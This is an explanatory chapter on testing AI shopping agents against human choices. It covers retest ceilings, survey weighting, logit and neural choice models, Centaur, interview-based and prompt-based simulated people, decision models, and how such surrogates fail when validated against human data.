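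Even a small correlation between one person's answers matters when each person answers many questions. ABxLab's human data consisted of 1,500 choices by 30 people. With a correlation of 0.05, these would be worth about 435 independent choices for estimating how often people pick the cheaper product, for example. Conjoint researchers allow for this by clustering their standard errors, which means calculating the uncertainty from differences between people instead of treating every answer as independent.

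Asking each person several questions is still worthwhile, since recruiting a person usually costs more than asking one more question. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.3, 137 people who answer ten questions each provide as much information as 369 people who answer one. Repeated questions also show how individuals differ, which single answers can't do. Using language models in place of people is even cheaper, but an evaluator needs human answers to check whether the models' answers are right.

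### The retest ceiling

The retest ceiling is how well people reproduce their own earlier choices, and it limits how well any agent or model can predict those choices. If an agent matches Maya on 75% of her choices, it may have learned all it can about her or missed a great deal, depending on how often she would make the same choices again.

Suppose Maya prefers the over-ear pair to the earbuds but picks it only 85% of the time. If she chooses twice, the chance that both choices are the same is

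0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

An agent that copied her perfectly, including her inconsistency, would also match her 74.5% of the time. But an agent that always bought the over-ear pair, her favourite, would match her 85% of the time, so the retest rate is not quite the highest possible match rate.

How far an agent can beat it depends on the menus. If Maya is completely settled on half of them and tosses a coin on the other half, she repeats 75% of her choices, and no agent can match her more than 75% of the time. In general, if people repeat a share r of their choices between two options, the best possible match rate lies between r and

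(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

When r is 75%, the upper limit is about 85%. An agent that matches its user 74% of the time could then be anywhere from almost perfect to about 11 points short. The evaluator can narrow this range by looking at the retest rate for each menu separately.

Measuring the retest rate requires asking some of the same questions twice. If the repeat comes too soon, people may remember their answers and appear more consistent than they are. If it comes months later, their tastes or circumstances may have changed. A gap of days or weeks, with the products in a different order, is a reasonable compromise. If the retest rate is near 75%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 289 independent repeats.

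Ellis and Huang changed the lotteries slightly between the two sets, so no subject answered exactly the same question twice. Nobody can therefore say how much better than 74% an agent could have done. The economic model's 75% is not the upper limit, since that model also had only 13 choices to learn from. The limit may well be lowest for the hard pairs, because four of the five in the first set came from an earlier experiment on people who choose differently when they face the same question again.

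### Reweighting an unrepresentative sample

Online surveys often attract too many people of one kind. An evaluator who knows the makeup of the target population can correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented respondents. Suppose half of an agent's users are under 35, but 320 of the 400 survey respondents are. If 70% of the younger respondents and 40% of the older ones choose earbuds, the unweighted share choosing earbuds is 64%, and weighting the two age groups equally lowers it to 55%.

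| | Share of users | Share of sample | Weight | Choose earbuds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50% | 80% | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 70% |
| 35 and over | 50% | 20% | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 40% |

In the survey, 64% of respondents chose earbuds, but weighting the responses lowers the estimate to 55%. An agent that bought earbuds for 64% of its users would match the uncorrected estimate exactly but be nine points above the corrected one.

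Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends heavily on the 80 older people. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

400² / (320 × 0.625² + 80 × 2.5²) = 256

So the 400 answers are worth about as much as 256 from a sample that needed no correction.

With several characteristics, such as age, sex, income and education, some combinations may have no respondents. Hainmueller and colleagues used entropy balancing, which keeps the weights as equal as possible while making the sample's averages match the population's on every chosen characteristic. Their sample was already close to the Swiss voting population, and weighting hardly changed the results.

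Weighting corrects only for characteristics the evaluator has measured. If people who like gadgets are more likely to answer a survey about headphones, weighting by age will not remove their extra influence. Asking what people own or have recently bought can help, if the same information exists for the agent's users.

Weights also cannot replace people who are missing from the sample altogether. Hainmueller and colleagues also ran their survey on students and staff at a university in Zurich, and it did not detect the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. Yet Schmidt and Bijmolt found that hypothetical bias was about 10% smaller in studies that used only students. Students may predict their own spending fairly well but still be a poor guide to other people's choices.

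## Building a model that predicts human choice

Surveys and experiments record choices only from the sets of options people saw, but a shopping agent keeps encountering new products and prices. A learned choice model predicts how often people would pick each option from a new set. Some models need only a few hundred choices because they assume a lot about how people choose. Others assume less and need far more data, or draw on what a language model has already learned from human writing.

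### Conditional logit

The conditional logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, is the Luce rule with each option's utility calculated from its features. If headphones differ only in price and rating, option i gets the score

V(i) = b₁ × price(i) + b₂ × rating(i)

and the probability of choosing it from menu S is

p(i, S) = exp(V(i)) / (sum of exp(V(j)) over all options j in S)

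The data consist of the price and rating of every option on each menu, and which option people chose. Fitting the model means finding the values of b₁ and b₂ that make those choices most probable. The fitted model then gives a probability for each option on any menu with known prices and ratings.

Suppose 100 shoppers choose from each of these menus:

| Menu | Option 1 | Option 2 | Number choosing option 1 |
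|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100, 4.0 stars | $140, 4.0 stars | 73 |
| B | $100, 4.5 stars | $100, 4.0 stars | 62 |
| C | $160, 4.8 stars | $100, 3.8 stars | 38 |

With two options, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between their scores. For menu A, ln(73/27) is about 1, so a $40 saving adds 1 to the score and b₁ is about −0.025 per dollar. For menu B, the options differ by half a star and ln(62/38) is about 0.5, so b₂ is about 1 per star. We can check these weights against menu C, where option 1 costs $60 more and has one more star. Its score should be lower by 0.025 × 60 − 1 = 0.5, which implies that 38% would choose it, as they did. In practice, software fits all the menus at once, which gives almost the same weights here.

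Dividing the rating weight by the price weight gives the trade-off in money, 1 / 0.025 = $40 per star. If the 300 choices are independent, the standard error is about $7.50, so the data are consistent with values from about $25 to $55. The model can also predict choices between products nobody in the sample saw. For example, it predicts that people would choose a $120 pair with 4.6 stars over an $80 pair with 4.0 stars 40% of the time, because the extra 0.6 stars are worth $24 but the pair costs $40 more.

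The evaluator should compare people and an agent on this ratio, not on the weights themselves. An agent with weights of −0.1 and 4 also values a star at $40, but it would choose the cheaper pair from menu A 98% of the time. Its weights are four times as large only because it chooses more consistently.

A conditional logit has no weight for a feature that was missing from its data. If none of the headphones in the data translated speech, for example, the model can't predict how much people would pay for that feature. It also assumes that all shoppers have the same tastes, and that the odds of choosing one product over another don't depend on which other products are available (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA).

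### Mixed logit

A mixed logit lets the weights differ between people and estimates how the weights are distributed. To predict a market share, it calculates the logit probability for each set of weights and averages those probabilities over the population.

Suppose half of shoppers care mostly about quality and choose a premium pair of headphones over a budget pair 90% of the time. The other half are bargain hunters and choose the premium pair 10% of the time, so each pair gets 50% of sales overall. A rival then launches a second premium pair that everyone finds exactly as attractive as the first. A conditional logit fitted to the overall shares would predict that the budget pair's share falls to 33%. In the mixed logit, IIA holds for each shopper but not for the market, so 1 in 19 quality shoppers and 9 in 11 bargain hunters still choose the budget pair, for an overall share of 44%. This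 prediction is more realistic because the new pair takes most of its sales from the other premium pair.

The evaluator usually chooses a shape for each weight's distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimates the distribution's centre and width. The software draws many sets of weights from these distributions and calculates how probable each person's whole series of choices would be under each set. It then adjusts the centres and widths until the observed series are as probable as possible. This method works best when each person makes several choices.

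The shape of the distribution assumed for the weight on price can matter. If it is a bell curve with a centre of −0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0125, the model implies that 2.3% of shoppers like paying more. For shoppers whose weight is close to zero, the value of a star in dollars is very large. Researchers often avoid this by using a distribution that allows only negative weights on price.

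A mixed logit can also predict what a particular person will do. The evaluator uses population data to estimate what kinds of shopper exist, then uses a few of the person's own choices to infer which kind she probably is. Before Maya has chosen anything, the model in the example gives a 50% chance that she will pick the premium pair over the budget one. If she picks the premium pair once, the probability that she is a quality shopper rises to 90%, and the chance that she picks it next time rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After a second premium choice, the chance that she picks it again is 89%.

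### Networks trained on lottery choices

With both logits, the researcher must decide how features combine into a score. With enough data, a neural network can learn this instead. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices13k, a set of 13,006 choice problems in which online participants picked one of two lotteries. They used it to compare networks that differed in what they were free to learn. Each network takes the possible payoffs and probabilities of both lotteries and outputs the probability that people choose the one on the left.

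Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, repeated this comparison on 9,831 of the problems and added his own model. He trained each model on 90% of the problems, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The last column below is the root mean squared error, roughly how far a typical prediction was from the actual share of choices.

| Model | What it learns | Mean squared error | Typical error, in percentage points |
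|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility network | How much people value each amount of money | 0.0222 | 14.9 |
| Cumulative prospect theory network | The same, and how people distort the chances of ranked outcomes | 0.0215 | 14.6 |
| Prospect theory network | The same, and how people distort each probability | 0.0206 | 14.4 |
| Value-based network | Any value for each lottery, judged separately | 0.0192 | 13.9 |
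| Context-dependent network | Any probability, from both lotteries together | 0.0134 | 11.6 |
| Random Rule Model | When people use each of 12 fixed rules | 0.0117 | 10.8 |
| Mixture of Theories | Which versions of value and probability distortion apply to each problem | 0.0114 | 10.7 |

The largest improvement comes from having the network process both lotteries together. Models that assign each lottery a value separately, as a logit does, fail to capture much of the pattern in people's choices, however flexible the value function is. No model could reach an error of zero, because the target is only an estimate of how often people would choose each lottery. If a problem has 50 independent choices that split evenly, sampling noise alone adds about 0.005 to the mean squared error.

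### The Random Rule Model

Peterson's best model, the Mixture of Theories, is hard to interpret. Seror's Random Rule Model is almost as accurate, and it breaks each prediction down into simple rules. One rule picks the lottery with the better worst outcome, another picks the one with the better best outcome, and a third compares their most likely outcomes. Others are based on the most striking difference between the lotteries, or on possible regret or disappointment. Two rules disregard the outcomes, with one always picking the left lottery and the other always picking the right.

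Suppose the left lottery offers an 80% chance of $40 and the right one a 25% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. To keep the example short, take five rules with these weights:

| Rule | Weight | Recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Better worst outcome | 0.20 | Neither (both can pay nothing) |
| Better best outcome | 0.10 | Right |
| Better most likely outcome | 0.20 | Left |
| Always left | 0.25 | Left |
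| Always right | 0.25 | Right |

The model ignores rules that don't favour either option. The predicted probability of choosing the left lottery is therefore the weight of the rules that recommend it divided by the weight of all the rules that recommend something:

(0.20 + 0.25) / (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 56%

The model has 143 fitted parameters, which determine how the weight on each rule depends on 12 features of the menu, such as the differences between the two lotteries in average payoff, worst outcome and variance. The rules themselves have no fitted parameters.

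The Random Rule Model closes 97% of the gap between the expected utility network and the Mixture of Theories. The Mixture of Theories is more accurate only when the models are trained on more than about 70% of the training problems. One reason is that the Random Rule Model is much less able to fit noise. When Seror randomly shuffled the choice frequencies among the problems, it did no better than predicting the same number every time, while the Mixture of Theories fitted the shuffled data about five times better than a constant prediction. The Mixture of Theories also lost far more accuracy when he applied the models to a different collection of lotteries. A standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees was more accurate than either model, with an error of 0.0096, but it doesn't break its predictions down into rules.

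The two rules that ignore the lotteries account for 54% of the average prediction. Without them, the model's error rises to 0.0201. Seror attributes their large share mostly to inattention among online participants, but says that these rules may also absorb the other rules' errors. The exact shares are uncertain. A different estimation method gave "always left" 11% instead of 28%, and a statistical test rejected the assumed formula for most of the weights.

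If inattention really is this common, it matters whether the evaluator compares the agent with all people or only attentive ones. The predictions of a model that accurately predicts the average choice partly reflect the choices of people who click without reading, and an agent gets no credit for buying more carefully than they do. With the Random Rule Model, an evaluator could remove the inattentive rules and compare the agent's choices with the predictions of the remaining rules. A version for shopping might have rules such as "buy the cheapest", "buy the highest rated" and "buy the first one listed", but learning when people use each rule would require choices from thousands of shopping menus.

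### Centaur: a language model trained on experiments

All of these models need someone to turn the options into numbers. A language model can read the product page and the user's message as they are, so it can in principle predict choices between options of any kind.

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata et al., 2024) trained a language model on 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning and planning, among other topics. Each was rewritten as text transcripts that include the instructions and what the participant saw and chose at each step.

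Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers left its original parameters unchanged and trained only newly added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. They scored the model only on the words that recorded a participant's choice, so it learned to predict people's behaviour rather than the wording of the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

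To test Centaur, the researchers held back a tenth of each experiment's participants from training. They also tested it on experiments unlike those in its training data: one with a new story around a familiar task, one with three options where the closest training experiments had two, and one on logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data. They measured accuracy by averaging the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice each person made. The figures below are these averages converted back into probabilities.

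| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models that the researchers had built for familiar experiments in all but one case. When Binz and colleagues ran Centaur through a learning task by itself, its simulated participants varied in their strategies much as people did.

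In the tests above, Centaur's input included the same participant's earlier choices in the experiment. To use it for Maya, an evaluator would give it a record of her past purchases followed by the new menu. The experiments were mostly laboratory tasks, so the results don't show how well Centaur would predict shopping.

### Agents built from interviews

An evaluator can give a language model a person's own account of their life instead of their past choices. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park, Carolyn Zou and colleagues had an AI interview each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The researchers then put the full transcript of each interview into a language model's prompt and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

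The study's best-known figure, 85%, is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and behaviour, the agents matched about 69% of people's answers. The people themselves gave the same answer two weeks later about 81% of the time, and dividing 69 by 81 gives 85%.

A model can sometimes beat the retest rate, so the agents' score of 85% doesn't mean they captured 85% of what could be predicted. Many answers are also easy to guess. Agents that knew only a person's demographic details scored 71% on the same scale, so the interview added 14 points. The interview-based agents did less well in economic games with real choices about money, where their correlation with people's behaviour was 66% as high as the correlation between people's own behaviour in the first test and the retest.

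An interview might help most in predicting the shopping choices of a user who has no purchase history. It would need to cover what the person buys and why, since their life story may not help much in predicting whether they prefer earbuds.

### Prompts based on a theory

A researcher who tries enough prompts will eventually find one that makes a language model reproduce almost any set of human choices. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives the example of a game in which people decide how much of $20 to give away. An instruction to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might match the data perfectly, but it makes no sense if there is only $5 to share. The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" could work for both amounts.

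One method is to write a set of prompts based on a theory of behaviour, then find the mixture of prompts that best reproduces people's choices in one situation. Before using the mixture to predict anything new, researchers test it on a related situation for which they also have human data.

The first application was to a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In an earlier experiment, 62% of people asked for 17 or 18 and 12% asked for 19. GPT-4o, with no special instructions, asked for 19 in 87% of trials.

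Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which described how many steps ahead a player thinks. The best mixture gave most of its weight to prompts in which this number varied from one to three or from zero to five. It reduced the distance between the model's answers and people's by 89% in the original game, and by 84% and 71% in two variants not used for fitting. A mixture of prompts such as "You always pick 17" matched people's answers perfectly in the original game but did worse than plain GPT-4o in both variants. Prompts naming historical figures barely improved the fit even in the original game.

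In the main test, 4,249 people each played one of 1,490 games, drawn at random from 883,320 that the researchers had generated by changing the rules. On average, the theory-based agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theory prediction, but only 1.22 times as much as a model that assigned every number equal probability. Plain GPT-4o and the game-theory prediction therefore both did worse than random guessing, so beating an unmodified language model may not be much of an achievement.

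A smaller test used choices about sharing money. The prompt described how much an agent cared about its own payoff, the total payoff and inequality, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers adjusted these numbers to fit six older experiments, then predicted what share of people would choose Option A in eight new three-player games. The predictions had a mean error of 20.6 percentage points, compared with 25.9 for plain GPT-4o. This is about a fifth lower, but still large. People were unanimous in one game and fairly evenly split in the other seven. Guessing 50% every time would have had a smaller error than the agents if those seven splits were within 16 points of even on average.

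An evaluator of shopping agents could use this method without relying on these results. They could fit prompts about price sensitivity and brand loyalty to people's choices of headphones, test the prompts on people's choices of suitcases, and use them for other products only if they pass that test.

### Decision models

In late 2026, several companies released decision models, which take a description of a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option. One of them is Jev, the model whose odds shifted when Rajput and colleagues added irrelevant options. A single call to a decision model returns all the probabilities, whereas an evaluator usually has to ask a language model the same question many times to estimate its choice probabilities.

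*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten decision models with eight language models as substitutes for people. It focuses on the four decision models that scored highest on a general benchmark: Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity's model.

Their results depend on the measure of closeness to people. One measure, the win rate, is the chance that a random answer from the model is more common among people than a random person's answer, so it rewards a model for finding the most popular answer. In the earlier example, where the three pairs of headphones had market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a model that always chooses the over-ear pair has a win rate of 50%, while a perfect copy of the market has only 31% (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2). The other main measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares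 the full set of probabilities, so it penalises a model for ignoring the less popular answers. It is zero for a perfect copy. With the researchers' small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero, the model that always chooses the over-ear pair scores about 2.6 bits, while one that gives each pair a probability of one third scores only 0.1.

The researchers used three sets of human data:

- **A spending survey.** The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had asked US households what they would do if their income were 10% higher or lower, with seven possible answers to each question. The models received the demographic details of 1,000 respondents. All four leading decision models had a lower KL divergence than every language model, at about 0.2 to 0.4 bits. The two best language models scored about 0.55, and the rest did worse than the 0.66 that comes from treating all seven answers as equally likely.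 Win rates were similar for both kinds of model.
- **Economic games.** People had played five games about sharing, trust and risk, in seven roles. The answers were amounts, so the researchers measured how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's. The leading decision models were closer than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons. The language models had higher win rates, because they concentrated on the most common answers.
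- **Job choices.** In a field experiment by Mas and Pallais (2017), applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home, at varying wages. As the wage gap changed, the decision models shifted gradually from one job to the other, as people did. The language models switched abruptly. The average distance from the human results was $1.14 an hour for the best decision model and $1.55 for the best language model.

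The job experiment is a useful template for measuring what people would pay for a feature. If g is the wage of the flexible job minus the wage of the standard one, the fitted curve is

probability of choosing the flexible job = m + (1 − 2m) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(b × g + c)))

where b measures sensitivity to pay, c is the appeal of flexibility when wages are equal, and m allows for mistakes. People are evenly split when g = −c / b. If b is 0.5 and c is 1, for example, they are split when the flexible job pays $2 less, so flexibility is worth $2 an hour. Someone who chooses at random will pick the better job half the time, so the share of inattentive people is twice m.

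Mas and Pallais estimated that 25% to 30% of applicants chose at random, while the leading decision models showed little or no inattention. Saxena and colleagues corrected for the estimated inattention in both the applicants and the models before comparing them. The models therefore resemble attentive applicants more than applicants as a whole. This may suit an evaluator whose human reference is a competent choice, but not one who wants the average choice.

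The games also show that the language models were weak competition. Treating every answer as equally likely came closer to people's answers than Jev did, and the other leading decision models improved on that by at most 2.4% of the scale. All of the human data predate the models' training, so the models may have seen some of the results. Their developers also didn't design them to predict people. When a decision model gives an option 70%, that may be its confidence that the option is right rather than a prediction that 70% of people would choose it. Saxena and colleagues recommend training future versions on human choices.

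The leading decision models' clearest advantage is cost. They cost between $0.006 and $0.031 per 1,000 calls and answered in about 0.3 seconds on average. An evaluator could get predictions for 10,000 menus for less than 50 cents. The cheapest paid language model cost $0.05 per 1,000 calls, but asking it each question 50 times to estimate probabilities would cost $25 for the same menus.

### Choosing a model

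For a shopping agent, a mixed logit is a good starting point. It expresses trade-offs in money, can predict both market shares and a particular user's choices, and can be fitted with the amount of data a conjoint survey provides. The more complex models are worth considering when the options are hard to describe with a few numbers, or when the evaluator has a very large amount of human data or almost none.

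| Model | Data needed | Individual or population | New options | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional logit | A few hundred choices with varied features | Population | Yes, if their features are already in the model | Average trade-offs in money |
| Mixed logit | Several choices each from a few hundred people | Both | Same, and better with near-duplicates | Market shares and a known user's next choice |
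| Neural network | Many choices from each of thousands of menus | Population | Only of the kind it was trained on | Accurate prediction in one well-studied area |
| Random Rule Model | Similar, but copes better with less | Population | Yes, if its rules apply to them | Seeing which simple rules could explain people's choices |
| Fine-tuned language model (Centaur) | Millions of past choices for training, plus the person's own | Both | Anything described in words | A person's next choice in an unfamiliar task |
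| Interview-based agent | About two hours with each person | Individual | Anything described in words | A user with no record of past choices |
| Theory-based prompts | Human choices from at least two related situations | Population | Anything described in words | New situations where a known theory should apply |
| Decision model | None to run it, but some human choices to check it | Population | Any list of options described in words | Cheap first estimates for many menus |

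## Testing the model against people and correcting its errors

A learned choice model can replace people only for the kinds of choices it has already predicted well. To identify these, the evaluator holds back some human choices while fitting the model, then compares the model's predictions with those choices. Which choices to hold back depends on how the evaluator plans to use the model.

| Test | Human choices to hold back | Failure it can reveal |
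|---|---|---|
| New people | Every choice by a random part of the sample | The model fits only the people in its data |
| New menus | Every choice involving certain products | The model has learned brands instead of features |
| Changed attribute | An experiment that varies one feature, such as price, at random | The model treats a high price as a sign of something else |
| New environment | Choices from another website or kind of task | The model has learned habits specific to one setting |
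| Spread | Any of the above, comparing all the answers as well as the average | The model predicts the favourite and neglects the rest |

### New people

Centaur passed the first test by predicting new participants' choices better than the original Llama did. Any such test should compare the model with a simpler method.

*Can you out-predict the AI?* describes a test in which 27 language models predicted how 1,511 people in Serbia had reacted to 56 social media posts each. The models received a survey-based description of each person. The best one was right 67% of the time, but a simple text classifier, which gives each word a weight, reached 69%. The classifier had the advantage of learning from human reactions first, but a much more sophisticated model added nothing to it. More detailed descriptions of people barely helped, whereas accuracy differed by 13 percentage points between the best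 and worst language models. The language models were better at predicting reactions to positive posts (67.9%) than to negative ones (54.8%).

For a shopping agent, the cheap alternatives might be a conditional logit and a rule that everyone buys the best seller.

### Simulated customers with a shopping assistant

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated customers on whole shopping trips. Forty people each did two tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, such as finding a chair for a home office and a jacket for a group hike. They put their choices in a shopping cart but didn't have to pay. The researchers then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description of each person's background, shopping habits and personality, and had it act as that person's "digital twin" on the same tasks.

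The twins matched people's decisions about whether to buy with an F1 score of 0.9. F1 combines the share of the twins' purchases that their humans also made with the share of the humans' purchases that the twins also made, and its maximum is 1. But all the participants found something to buy, so a program that always bought something would have scored 1 without any information about them.

Matching the exact product people bought was much harder. A twin and its human chose the same one in only 1.3% of cases, or one pair in 80. Amazon sells so many products that people might not have repeated their own choices either, so a fairer comparison is how often two different people chose the same product. About 20 people did each task, and 23% of their selections were duplicates. If those duplicates came in pairs, any two people doing the same task had about a 1.2% chance of matching. The twins may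 therefore have matched their own humans no more often than another participant would have.

The twins' choices were also too similar to one another, with duplicates making up 45% of their selections. This may be partly because the researchers ran Claude at a low temperature, which makes its answers more repetitive. The twins also clicked on more of the recommended products than people did (1.9 against 1.2 per session) and asked more of the suggested follow-up questions (0.78 against 0.13).

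### The spread of choices

Twins that vary less than the people they stand in for are a particular problem when judging shopping agents, because agents also tend to buy the same thing for everybody. An agent that bought one popular monitor for all its users would match the twins' choices more often than the people's.

The training that turns a language model into an assistant may be partly responsible. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to give answers that people approve of. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had both kinds of model play simple games such as rock paper scissors, and measured the probability of each model's most likely next move. Base models were much less predictable than assistant models, but a less predictable model is not always more like people. The assistant models were more predictable after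 a win or a tie than after a loss, which the paper describes as a common human habit. The base models were about as predictable after a win as after a loss, and slightly less predictable after a tie.

The evaluator therefore has to compare the model's distribution of answers with people's. Language models often fail this test. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) tested them on the game in which players ask for between 11 and 20 shekels, and found that nearly all advanced approaches failed to reproduce the distribution of human answers. Manning and Horton did better with mixtures of prompts because they first fitted the mixtures to human choices.

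### Customers who leave

Even a realistic distribution can hide errors about particular groups. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a match for their child, and 793 of them paid. They could leave the conversation, and most did. In most tests of simulated customers, researchers tell participants what to buy, so nobody loses interest.

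Chen took 374 of the conversations, stopped each at up to three places and had a language model write the customer's next message. Another language model then scored the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points higher for those who didn't.

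| Customers who never paid | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |

One real customer wrote "Busy", while the simulated one asked how much the service cost. The simulator also overstated the effect of sales pressure. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. The simulator's average error for buyers was small, but it still overstated the share of them who were considering the offer, at 46.6% instead of 33.7%.

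The obvious remedy is to tell the simulator that customers may be uninterested or impatient. This cut the overall error from +0.24 to −0.04, so the simulator would have passed a test of the average. But it became more resistant when playing both groups, including people who went on to buy. The error was now +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, and the gap between the groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29.

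The test covers one service in one country, and a language model assigned the stages. It also covers only the next message, while errors could build up over a whole conversation. For a shopping agent, the test suggests checking the model's predictions separately for people who bought and people who left without buying. This requires records of both groups, but shops often keep records only of buyers.

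### New products and changed prices

An evaluator often wants to know what would happen if one thing changed, for example if the earbuds cost $20 more. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) tested this with 40 supermarket products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price. They asked 991 people whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price, and asked GPT-4o mini the same questions.

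People became less likely to buy as the price rose, but GPT-4o mini was most likely to buy at intermediate prices. Leaving out the price of zero, which is rare in shops, did not remove this pattern.

The cause appears to be that the model infers other facts from the price. When Gui and Toubia asked it to fill in what the customer had paid last time, a competing product's price, and the number of days before the product expired, its answers all rose with the current price. These things tend to rise together in real shops. But an experiment should change only the price, and the model was in effect responding to a different shop at each price.

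Adding the missing details to the prompt only partly solved the problem. Describing the customer's age, income and other traits improved the results, but past a certain length, more description made them worse. Stating a competitor's price caused a new error, in which simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. The model seems to give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt.

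Participants in human experiments usually don't know what the researchers are varying, but Gui and Toubia told each model that the price was chosen at random, gave its range and asked it to predict the customer's answer. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

They also tested predictions for new products. They trained GPT-4o mini on people's answers about three groups of products, such as drinks and snacks, then had it predict answers about the fourth. The table gives the average error in the predicted share of people who would buy:

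| Model | Not told that prices were random | Told that prices were random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no extra training | 53 points | 40 points |
| GPT-4o mini, trained on people's answers | 13 points | 11 points |

In the second row, the model received the same kind of instructions in training and in the test. An error of 11 points is better than it sounds, because even a perfect model would show an error of up to about seven points by chance when each human figure comes from about 90 people and each prediction from 50 model answers. The human answers were stated preferences, though, so this model has learned to predict what people say they would buy.

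The evaluator can run the same kind of test on a model of headphone purchases by leaving out every choice that involves earbuds, fitting the model to the rest, and checking its predictions for earbuds at several random prices.

### New environments

A model can also predict well in one kind of task and badly in another. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of language models, each consisting of a base model and the assistant its developer made from it. The paper calls the assistants "aligned", meaning only that they have had this further training, not that they share a particular user's preferences. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, including bargaining over money and deciding whether to trust a seller.

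| Task | Base model predicted better | Assistant predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal happened within single games. In bargaining, assistants did better in the first round by 61 pairs to 32, and base models did better from the second round on by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that assistants learn to give answers people approve of, and that people come closer to approved behaviour in simple, one-off choices. After a few rounds, people start to retaliate, bluff and hold grudges. The assistants did no better when the models were asked to predict what a human would do, losing 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

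The explanation is plausible, but the results don't prove it. The one-round games came from a different dataset, and textbook examples of them are common in the text that models learn from. Also, the researchers scored the models by correlation, which ignores constant errors. A model whose predictions were all 20 points too high could still have a perfect correlation with people's choices.

Choosing headphones from a menu is more like choosing between lotteries than like haggling, so an assistant model may be a reasonable stand-in for a person making that choice. For haggling over a used car or a long conversation with a seller, the evaluator should also try a base model. A model that has passed a test on menu choices still needs a separate test on conversations.

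### The dispute over Centaur

The most prominent disagreement about such models concerns Centaur. Critics dispute how well it simulates people and whether it explains anything about how they think.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole series of choices. Predicting the next choice can be much easier. If Maya nearly always buys the same brand of coffee, a model that repeats her last purchase will usually be right. But if the model has to generate a series from its own previous outputs, it will repeat the same brand every time, even after the price doubles.

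In one test, Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 choices, the odds swapped. The comparison data came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people. Centaur predicted the next choice in these data better than Llama did, but when it made all the choices itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs, it never switched at all, and Llama behaved more like the data.

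Two other tasks used human data. In one, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur, which had trained on this task, predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but did not show this pattern when it made the choices itself. In the other, a card-sorting test outside its training, it made many more errors than people do.

Binz and colleagues had reported better results for the exploration task, with Centaur earning and exploring about as much as people in their simulations. Some of the disagreement may arise because they measured Centaur's rewards and how strongly it favoured unfamiliar options, while Namazova and colleagues measured how often it chose the better option.

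In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed information that a participant would need from four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. When they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J", Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of past choices, it did so on two. Centaur must therefore get some of its accuracy from patterns in people's earlier answers. But it also uses the task description, since it did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions.

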